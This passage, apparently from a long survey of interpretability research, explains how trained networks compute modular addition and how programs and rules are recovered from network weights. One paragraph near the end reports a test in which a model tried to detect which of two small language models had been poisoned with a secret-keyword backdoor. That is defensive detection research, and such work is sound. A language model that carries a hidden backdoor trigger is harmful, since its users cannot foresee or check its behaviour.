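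In a second task, two inputs had the XOR pattern, and a third input separated the two classes by a distance Δ on either side of zero. The simplest solution was to ignore the XOR pattern and use the third input alone. Trained networks did this only when Δ was above about 0.82. Below that, they learned the XOR solution because it was quicker to learn.

These results depend on the conditions. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the groups were still active in two of the three contexts, but the runs varied and some didn't produce the best features. The theory also assumes that the data have a convenient statistical structure, and it is informative only if the network has few distinct groups. A penalty on large weights, which most practical training includes, might change which design training produces.

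### Modular addition

Modular addition, the best-studied case, is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. The networks usually receive each number as a set of flags, one for each possible value, and output a score for each possible answer.

A designer could compile the rule as a table with one AND unit for each pair of numbers, which takes 12,769 units for modulus 113. A much smaller network computes the remainder. With s = a + b,

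r = s − 113 × [ReLU(s − 112) − ReLU(s − 113)]

The bracket is a ramp that subtracts 113 once the sum s reaches 113. Because s is never negative, a third ReLU unit can pass it on unchanged. Each answer c then gets the score 2cr − c², where r is the remainder. This score equals r² − (r − c)², so it is highest when c = r. For 100 + 20, the remainder is 7, and the answers 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48.

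So three units are enough, apart from constants. But the right answer leads by only 1, and the output weights go up to 25,312.

#### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. It soon memorized those pairs but started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. The algorithm they found inside the trained network used neither tables nor remainders.

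It places the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle A = 360° × ka/113, and b becomes B in the same way. Going past a full turn brings the angle back to the start, so the circle does the wrapping. The network then computes

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For each possible answer c, with angle C, it combines these two values into cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.

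At frequency 1, the next number along would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2, because one step along the list is a big jump around most of these circles.

The evidence for this is unusually strong. The map from the 512 units to the 113 scores depends almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value.

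One probable reason training doesn't find the remainder network is that its weights are in the thousands. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and their network didn't grok without regularization of this kind. The remainder is also a natural idea only for someone who already knows that the flags stand for numbers in a certain order, and the network has to learn this from the examples.

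#### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks don't all add the angles in the same way. They named the method above the Clock. It has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. The other method, the Pizza, needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

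The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, which is half of 14. The opposite direction is 1, which is half of 2, and since 14 and 2 are the same time, the network can treat opposite directions alike. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the score is

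|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

where the first factor drops to zero for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59. In a transformer whose attention they held constant, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 33% of pairs right with one circle and 91% with three, because the circles do poorly on different pairs. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. As the researchers moved gradually from constant to ordinary attention, the trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later.

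At least by a strict standard, most of the networks in these experiments used neither of the two well-understood algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. Some networks placed them on lines or on more complicated curves.

#### One family of solutions

Later work has brought the Clock and the Pizza closer together. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a construction that needs just one layer of ReLU units and no attention. Each unit has a frequency and two random angles φ and ψ, called phases:

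unit = ReLU(cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ))

weight from the unit to answer c = cos(C + φ + ψ)

A single unit is almost useless because it adds between −2 and 2 to the score, while its average contribution over all possible phases is only 0.135 × cos(A + B − C). Over many units, the noise cancels out and the average remains. The paper proves that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the layer gets wider.

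That average has the form of a Clock. If we now make the two phases equal in every unit, it becomes

0.212 × |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

This is the Pizza formula. In a network like this, the difference between the two algorithms comes down to whether the phases match.

Trained networks can closely resemble this construction. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU units on all the pairs for modulus 23. Each unit ended up with one of the 11 possible frequencies. The same weights process both numbers, so each unit's two input phases are equal, and its output phase was twice that value, as in the formula. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, which makes the noise cancel. *Assign and Add* (2026) compared one unit of a trained transformer with a formula Andrey Gromov worked out by hand in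 2023 and found a near-perfect match.

He et al. also explain which frequency a unit ends up with. Its random initial weights contain all the frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and with the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others. So the form of the solution is predictable, but the role of each unit depends on its random initial weights.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They looked at all the units of one frequency together, just before the ReLU, in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs filled a disc, as in a Pizza network. They proved that this happens when the phases match, and that independent phases produce a four-dimensional shape.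 Across hundreds of trained networks, transformers with and without ordinary attention had nearly the same distribution of phases. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, had independent phases.

A newer result seems to contradict this. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, and got 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks for modulus 31 with several learning rules and got between 0.976 and 0.990 every time, so by that measure they were all Clocks. But the measure describes only the pattern of the outputs, so it can't show how a network computes them. A network with independent phases would also score high, without multiplying anything.

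*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a trained network similarly narrows down the answer, but to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. The right answer is the number that belongs to all of these groups.

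McCracken and colleagues explain why a few frequencies are enough by deriving a formula for how many random frequencies a network needs. For modulus 113, four frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the top score at least half the time. For modulus 12,769, which is 113 squared, the number needed only doubles to eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

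Whether this makes the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm depends on what a description is for. The abstract description correctly predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. But predicting which pairs a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing that the Pizza does poorly on numbers opposite each other on the circle.

#### The right basis and the right units

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication multiply by adding exponents, using the same kind of circles as before. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Researchers had previously sorted the numbers by size, and the weights seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested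 a different and less readable algorithm. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, it becomes clear that the trained network uses a few distinct frequencies.

The type of unit also matters. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) considers networks whose units compute a sine instead of ReLU. Two such units are enough for any modulus and any number of terms. One computes the sine of the total angle, the other computes its cosine (a sine shifted by a quarter turn), and the output weights combine them into a score for each answer.

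To add m numbers modulo p, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases needs a width that grows with m and is at least (m − p)/(p + 2), so adding 1,000 numbers modulo 23 takes at least 40 units. Such a network also can't be exact for two different numbers of terms unless those numbers differ by a multiple of p. In this case, the construction was a good guide to what training would achieve. Sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums far longer than those they had trained on, while ReLU networks fell to the level of guessing.

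### Ordinary addition

The ramp that computes a remainder also handles ordinary addition, one digit at a time. If s is the sum of two digits and the carry from the right, then

new carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

and the digit to write is s minus ten times the new carry. For 48 + 37, the first sum is 15, which gives a 5 and a carry of 1, and the second is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Mehta and colleagues had language models write transformers for algorithmic tasks inspired by an addition task called AdderBoard. Once its networks were accurate, the best language model shrank them from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average. In the median run, the smallest perfect network was 29 times smaller than the first perfect one. The size of a hand-coded network therefore depends partly on how long someone kept trying to shrink it, and a trained adder's larger size doesn't show that its algorithm is worse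 or less tidy. Training may need spare units to get started, as the Game of Life shows.

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and what they learn is harder to identify. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which presents a theory of how networks acquire features, cites earlier work that found circular features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic, similar to those that networks learn for modular addition.

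Circles could help even in ordinary addition, where nothing wraps around. A circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit exactly, and one with a much longer period gives the rough size of the answer. For example, if the sum of 48 and 37 ends in 5 and lies between 81 and 90, it has to be 85. A network using both circles would compute the exact last digit and the approximate size in parallel, without carrying any digits.

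But finding circles in a language model doesn't show that it adds in this way, because it could rely on many rules of thumb that each cover some of the sums, with only a few of the rules using the circles. In the small transformer, removing the five frequencies destroyed its ability to add, while removing the others did no harm. A language model needs the same kind of test, on sums where carrying, estimating and rules of thumb would lead to different errors.

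### More ANDs than units

The compiled networks so far have mostly used at least one unit for each condition they compute, but fewer can be enough. Suppose a network has to compute the AND of every pair of six flags. The obvious design has one unit for each of the 15 pairs, but ten units are enough if no more than two flags are ever on at once.

Each of the ten units watches three flags, adds them up and subtracts 1. The unit 123, for instance, computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 1). The ten groups are:

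123, 124, 135, 146, 156, 236, 245, 256, 345, 346

Every pair of flags appears in exactly two groups. To read the AND of a pair, the next layer takes the average of those two units. If flags 1 and 2 are on, only the units 123 and 124 are active, and both output 1:

| AND to read | Units | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 123, 124 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 123, 135 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 124, 245 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 345, 346 | 0 |

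The reading is 1 for the right pair and at most 0.5 for any other. The next layer can remove the 0.5 readings with a bias, just as ReLU removed the small negative readings when three variables shared two dimensions. This is computation in superposition, because the network computes the ANDs in shared units as well as storing them in a shared space.

The saving depends on the flags being rare. If flags 1, 2 and 5 are all on, the three correct ANDs output 1, but so do "1 and 3", "2 and 4" and "5 and 6", which are false. The design also makes the units hard to interpret one at a time. Unit 123 is active for three different ANDs, and it identifies one of them only in combination with a second unit.

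The saving grows quickly with the number of flags. With 100 flags there are 4,950 pairs, but 100 units can be enough if each is connected to a random two-thirds of the flags. The reading for a pair is the average output of all the units connected to both of its flags. About 95% of such random choices give every true AND a reading of 1 and every false AND a reading below 1, again provided that at most two flags are on. A false AND that shares a flag with the true one typically reads about 0.67, but a few read much closer to 1, so a designer who expects noise would add more units.

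It is less clear whether trained networks do this. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied comes closest. A table for modulus 113 needs 12,769 ANDs, but the transformer uses 512 units and passes their results to the 113 scores through about ten directions. Its task is easier than the ten-unit network's, though, because only one answer is right at a time and it has to output only the sum of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves.

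The network for modulus 23 had 512 units for 529 input pairs, almost enough for a lookup table with one unit per pair, but it still learned waves. So a shortage of units can't be the only reason a network spreads a computation over many units. In the context task, too, units respond to mixtures of contexts even though there are as many context groups as contexts. This mixing saves no units, and it arises because it is faster to learn.

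The compressed *Tracr* model stores variables in overlapping directions, but its layers are still the frozen ones from the compiler. Each layer expands the residual stream back to its full size before using it. Because every operation still has its own units, superposition is limited to how the model stores variables.

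## Reading a program back out of trained weights

Researchers studied the weights of trained networks directly, one network at a time, and worked out how the networks add numbers. Decompilation aims to automate this work by recovering a readable program from a network's weights. An exact program always exists for a ReLU network, but it is usually far too long to read, so the open question is whether a short one also exists.

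### Every ReLU network is a list of rules

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its sum unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the remaining weighted sums combine into a single linear formula for the output. Each pattern of on and off units therefore gives one rule of the form "if these units are on and the others are off, apply this formula". A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns, so the complete list of rules is finite and describes the network exactly.

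In the eight-unit fan controller, the three units that only copy values never cut anything off, so we can ignore them. The other five could form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. For permitted inputs with a demand above 0, only five occur:

| Units that are on | When | Formula for the output |
|---|---|---|
| q | 30 degrees or less | 20 |
| r₁, q | alarm off, 31 degrees | 20 |
| r₁, r₂, q | alarm off, 32 degrees or more | 20 |
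| r₁, e, p | alarm on, 31 degrees | y + 100a + 100x − 3,200 |
| r₁, r₂, e, p | alarm on, 32 degrees or more | y + 100a − 100 |

With the alarm on at 31 degrees, the fourth formula gives y + 100 + 3,100 − 3,200 = y. The fifth also gives y whenever the alarm is on. So the five rules simplify to the original one, which outputs y if the alarm is on and the temperature is above 30, and 20 otherwise.

This works only for whole degrees. If the thermometer reports fractions, three more patterns occur, all with the alarm on and the temperature between 30 and 31. At 30.25 degrees and a demand of 70, for instance, only r₁ and e are on, and the output is 0. The formula containing 100x now applies to a range of temperatures, where every tenth of a degree changes the fan speed by 10. The list of eight rules is still exact, but it can no longer be simplified to the rules the designer intended.

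A recovered program can therefore be judged separately on its readability, its faithfulness to the network, and the range of inputs it holds for. The one-line fan rule is readable, but it is faithful only for whole degrees. The eight-rule list also covers fractions of a degree but is harder to read.

The number of rules can grow exponentially with depth. Take a layer of two units, for x between 0 and 1:

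u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − ½), output = 2u − 4v

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If we feed it into an identical layer, the result rises and falls twice, and each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten layers have 20 units and 1,024 patterns. Thirty layers have 60 units and more than a billion patterns, all of which occur. A list with one rule for each pattern would be too long for anyone to read, but the network has a short program: repeat 30 times "if x ≤ ½ then 2x, else 2 − 2x". A huge list of rules therefore doesn't prove that a network is complicated, because the list may be long only because it doesn't use repetition.

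Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen give another exact translation in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*. They translate ReLU networks with rational weights into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, and back. The network's values must first be scaled down to that range, so the translation requires a bound on them, much as a gate does. The theorem is about what the formulas can express, and it doesn't make them shorter or clearer than the weights.

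### Compiled and written networks

If a network was compiled from a short program, we know there is a short program to find. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They then trained a transformer with a design borrowed from speech recognition to produce each program from its compiled weight matrices.

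The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program. Exact matches rose to 30% in an easier test, where the decompiler saw the correct beginning of the program before predicting each next piece. In one equivalent pair, one program took the absolute value of a number where the other replaced negative numbers with zero. Both gave the same result because the number was a count and could never be negative.

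The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it reads. Thurnherr and Riesen also warn that a person may need several minutes to work out what even these short programs do.

Written networks can be read in the same way. Goworek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of Astra's Breakout network and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

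The two models also agreed on how the network works, and their account fits the plan Astra gave when it wrote the weights. Of the six active units in the first layer, two detect the ball's direction and four compute its landing point. No part of the network uses information about the bricks. Its high score comes entirely from never missing the ball, which would be hard to tell from the score alone.

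These networks don't have to play well to be readable. The same two models also decompiled written networks that scored only 14 and 1, and the programs matched them in every state tested, mistakes included. The range of inputs on which a program matches its network depends on the weights. The decision units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so its decompiled programs match it even on boards that could never occur in a game. The corresponding weights in a network by Opus 5.5 are only 3 or −3, so its units can be partly on, as the fan controller's ramp is at 30.25 degrees. Exact rules for that network hold only on boards that can occur.

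A program can be read out of untidy weights, though tidy ones make it easier. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani built recurrent networks from counters, then shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design. In one task, Astra had to find the number of steps after which each output of a six-counter network starts to repeat. The answer can exceed 10 trillion, but a permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and combined the lengths with the Chinese remainder theorem. It got all 20 cases right without running the network. Across the whole benchmark, it passed all 478 tests on networks whose weights were constructed rather than trained.

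### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

Nobody knows in advance whether a short program exists for a trained network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from an exact but enormous program and try to shrink it. Their method applies to small, ordinarily trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2.

The first step relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, this sum has two parts at each position, one for the token and one for the position number. An attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, so it splits into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a table in the program. The token-with-token table, for example, has a row and a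 column for every token and shows how strongly one token attends to another. A person can read such a table however many hidden dimensions the transformer has.

The program then has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers, and MLP layers become functions of these variables. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the program is 13 lines long: four for the scores, two for the averages that attention computes, one for the MLP, and six for the output.

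Layer normalisation would stop the separate parts from simply adding up, because it divides the values at each position by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by fixed numbers, which they adjust to keep the transformer's behaviour as close as possible to the original. If the behaviour still changes too much, decompilation fails at this step.

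The exact program grows quickly with depth. With four heads per layer and each MLP split into functions of one variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Attention needs a table for every pair of variables, so the program has 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one.

The second step prunes the program. Gradient descent learns which parts to keep, with a penalty for each part kept and another for departing from the original transformer's predictions. The method replaces each removed part with a constant. It prunes whole groups of lines first and expands only the groups that remain, so it never has to write out millions of lines.

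Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with operations from a small library. One operation attends to the previous position, and another marks the largest number in a list. If no operation fits, the method makes the tables as sparse as possible and rounds their entries to whole numbers, but a person has to inspect the functions.

To count as a success, the program must match the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs. An input counts as a match only if both make the same prediction at every position that counts in training, so one different token in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch.

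### What the recovered programs do

The two transformers whose programs have 56 and 16,201,616 lines both find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both programs shrink to the same three lines. The short program averages each symbol's token flags over all positions and picks the symbol with the highest average. For the string a, b, b, c, the averages are 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c, so the program picks b.

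A transformer that copies a list with no repeated items uses two attention steps. The first labels each position with the token before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. For example, if the transformer is copying 14, 23, 6 and has just written 23, it finds the 6, which is labeled 23, and writes 6 next. Researchers had earlier found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models.

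The sorting transformer outputs the sorted list one number at a time. Attention is strongest on the smallest number that is larger than the current one, and an MLP turns this preference into a definite choice. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out evenly, and the MLP turns this into a signal to stop. The Tracr sorting program instead finds each number's place by counting the numbers smaller than it.

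Another transformer reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and predicts which symbols may come next. Averaging gives it each symbol's share of the string, not the count, so it also needs a measure of length. The marker at the start of the string occurs exactly once, so its share provides that measure. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the share is 0.5 for opening brackets, 0.25 for closing brackets and 0.25 for the marker. The opening share minus the closing share equals the marker's share, so the depth is one. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as this difference is less than four times the marker's share.

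### Programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues tested the 2024 RASP length-generalization conjecture, which holds that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right. This may be because the transformer learns something like that program. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

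On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one transformer stayed accurate on the longest inputs, and each of these tasks yielded a program. The other three tasks (copying with repeats, parity and binary addition) yielded no programs. The experiments also covered 17 formal languages, where the transformer has to predict which symbols a set of rules allows next. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on 14 of these languages, and nine of the 14 yielded programs. The three languages on which they failed to generalize yielded none.

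When the method fails, as it did on the other five languages, a short program may still exist in a form that it can't handle. One of the five is simply the strings that never contain three zeros in a row, and its transformer was perfect at every length. Another is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, although the method worked for maximum depths of two, four and 12. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in all five cases. Five of 14 is more than a third, although Huang and colleagues call such failures uncommon.

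They also trained ten transformers per task from different random starting weights:

| Task | Accurate on longest inputs | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| The same in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
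| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the simplest tasks, training always led to the same program. The link between yielding a program and being accurate on longer inputs is strong but not exact. Two transformers in the last row yielded programs although neither was accurate on the longest inputs, so a network can follow a short program that is wrong.

Whether a short program can match a transformer may also depend on the range of inputs it has to cover. Six transformers were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on long ones. No short program matched any of them at first, perhaps because it also had to reproduce their erratic mistakes on long inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled, and the other three still failed badly. The three new programs can't explain why the transformers go wrong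 on longer inputs, because they no longer match the transformers there.

These programs are closer to the network than a program fitted to its outputs, because most of their parts come from the network's own weights. But pruning shows only that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the predictions. As with circuits, several different sets of parts may be enough.

### Training a transformer to be a program

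Another approach is to restrict the transformer before training so that it can always be converted into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, gave every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, as Tracr does. Each attention head reads a fixed choice of variables and, in most cases, copies a value from exactly one position. Each MLP is a lookup table. During training, these choices start as probabilities and gradually become definite. The trained transformer can then be converted directly into a Python program that computes the same function.

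Faithfulness is therefore guaranteed, but the programs can still be hard to read. On inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, they were more than 99% accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and consisted largely of rules of thumb. One of its attention heads checked for a 1 when filling the early places in the sorted list and for a 4 when filling the later ones. If it found a 4, the program became more likely to write 4 in places three to six. RASP can sort with two layers and one head, so a much shorter program was possible.

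Restricted transformers are also harder to train. Standard ones did better on most of the tasks, and on the hardest version the gap was more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, since they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks where training didn't produce one. But their program did better than a standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, scoring 76.1 out of 100 compared with 70.5.

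### Rules from ordinary classifiers

For classifiers, researchers have been extracting rules since the 1990s. Some methods work through the units one by one. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, do this for ReLU networks whose inputs are categories, and illustrate it with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. After simplification, with flags for "red" and "not small", its two units are

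n₁ = ReLU(3 × red + not small − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + not small − 1)

and the tomato is ripe if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. The second unit is the familiar AND. The first is a gate that passes "not small" if the tomato is red. Both are 1 for red tomatoes that aren't small and 0 for all others, so the network's rule is "ripe if red and medium or big".

The rules are exact, but their number can grow very quickly. If a unit takes input from ten others with five rules each, there are up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations to check. Lal and Mithal always list the features in the same order, which lets them discard contradictory combinations quickly. They note that methods of this kind tend to be more faithful and less readable than methods that use only inputs and outputs.

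Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, took the second route with two medical classifiers. They trained a decision tree to imitate each network, turned its branches into rules, and removed rules that seemed unnecessary:

| Task | Network's accuracy | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 14 rules, 89% | 4 rules, 92% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 31 rules, 72% | 8 rules, 73% |

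Four rules are easy to read, but Alsowail and colleagues say the extracted rules only approximate the network. The accuracies measure how often the rules give the correct diagnosis, not how often they agree with the network. If removing a rule improves the diagnosis, the remaining rules classify better but don't necessarily describe more accurately how the network works.

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, extract approximate rules from the units inside a network. For each class, they record which units are on for nearly all of its examples (95%, say) and which are off. They then pick the units that contribute most and turn each into a condition by choosing a threshold. In a large image classifier, they find the parts of the picture that each condition depends on and ask a person to name them. In one resulting rule, the classifier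 recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears. The rule is readable, but it doesn't explain how the network detects a nose, which takes most of its layers.

### Language models reading trained weights

One can give the weights to a language model and ask what the network does, instead of using a special method. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the plain-text weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the networks.

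Claude was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network had stopped training after three steps because the network's stored variance estimates were near 0.729. The software starts a running estimate of each unit's variance at 1 and keeps 90% of the old value at each step, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three steps.

Claude was much worse at working out what the weights meant. It recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals, and noticed that the weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles, from the rest. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles became 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that those four belonged together, but it assumed the usual order, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong, including one in which it mistook automobiles and trucks for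 deer and horses.

Another network sorted satellite pictures into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but it called that output "frog" when it was actually trees. So it read part of the structure from the weights but took the meaning of the outputs from a dataset it knew. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and never asked Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input. Tracing 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator may also be too much for any reader.

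Goworek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with game-playing networks. Given the weights, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. But the first-layer weights largely show the layout of the board, because weights from a cell get no gradient and stay small if no object ever appears there during training. A heatmap of the weight sizes makes Breakout's paddle or a maze visible to a person too.

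They then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In a Whac-A-Mole game, Astra identified the nine holes and the game itself, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, where the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, Astra described the movement correctly but missed that the spaceship fires the obstacles, and it labelled the game Frogger. Astra mostly identified where things were, but not what the actions did.

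In another test, Astra had to identify which of two small language models had been poisoned to write gibberish after a secret keyword. It was right in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training. But it never found the keyword or described the behaviour, the two things an inspector would most want to know.

These results aren't directly comparable with the perfect decompilation of the written Breakout network, because there the models could analyse the weights with Python and here they couldn't. But Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani allowed Python throughout and still found a gap between written and trained weights. Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 were on trained weights. In tasks that involved reading a property of a network, it passed all 60 tests where the weights and the task description were enough to determine the answer, and 65 of 126 where the answer also depended on real data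 it couldn't see. So the missing data may matter as much as whether the weights were written or trained. Models are also improving quickly at these tasks. On 15 of the hardest tests with unseen photographs, Astra passed one and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14.

### Tasks that may have no short program

The best argument for treating trained networks as programs comes from small transformers that stay accurate on inputs three times as long as any in their training. The recovered programs explain this accuracy, which memorization can't. But people could already write short programs for the tasks these transformers perform. The results are therefore poor evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a short program, such as recognising a face or judging a film review.

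It is difficult to read a program out of a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Astra's hand-designed rules got about half of the digits right, far fewer than a trained network. The trained network had 784 inputs, two layers of 32 units, and ten outputs, for a total of 26,506 weights and biases. An exact list of rules for this network exists, but each rule needs a weight from every pixel to every output plus ten constants, or 7,850 numbers. Four rules contain more numbers than the whole network, and none of the rules is readable by itself.

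This suggests that much of what the network learned is detail about how people write, which a faithful program would have to include somewhere. Putting that detail into a condition called "has a loop" would make the program shorter, but evaluating the condition would still require a network or something as complicated. None of this rules out a short program that recognises digits equally well.

Large language models probably contain both kinds of computation. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. They think parts of a model might follow short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads as a sign of this. They haven't yet applied their method to a language model. Anyone describing part of a model as a program would also need to state which inputs it covers, since the rest of the model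 could override it on others.
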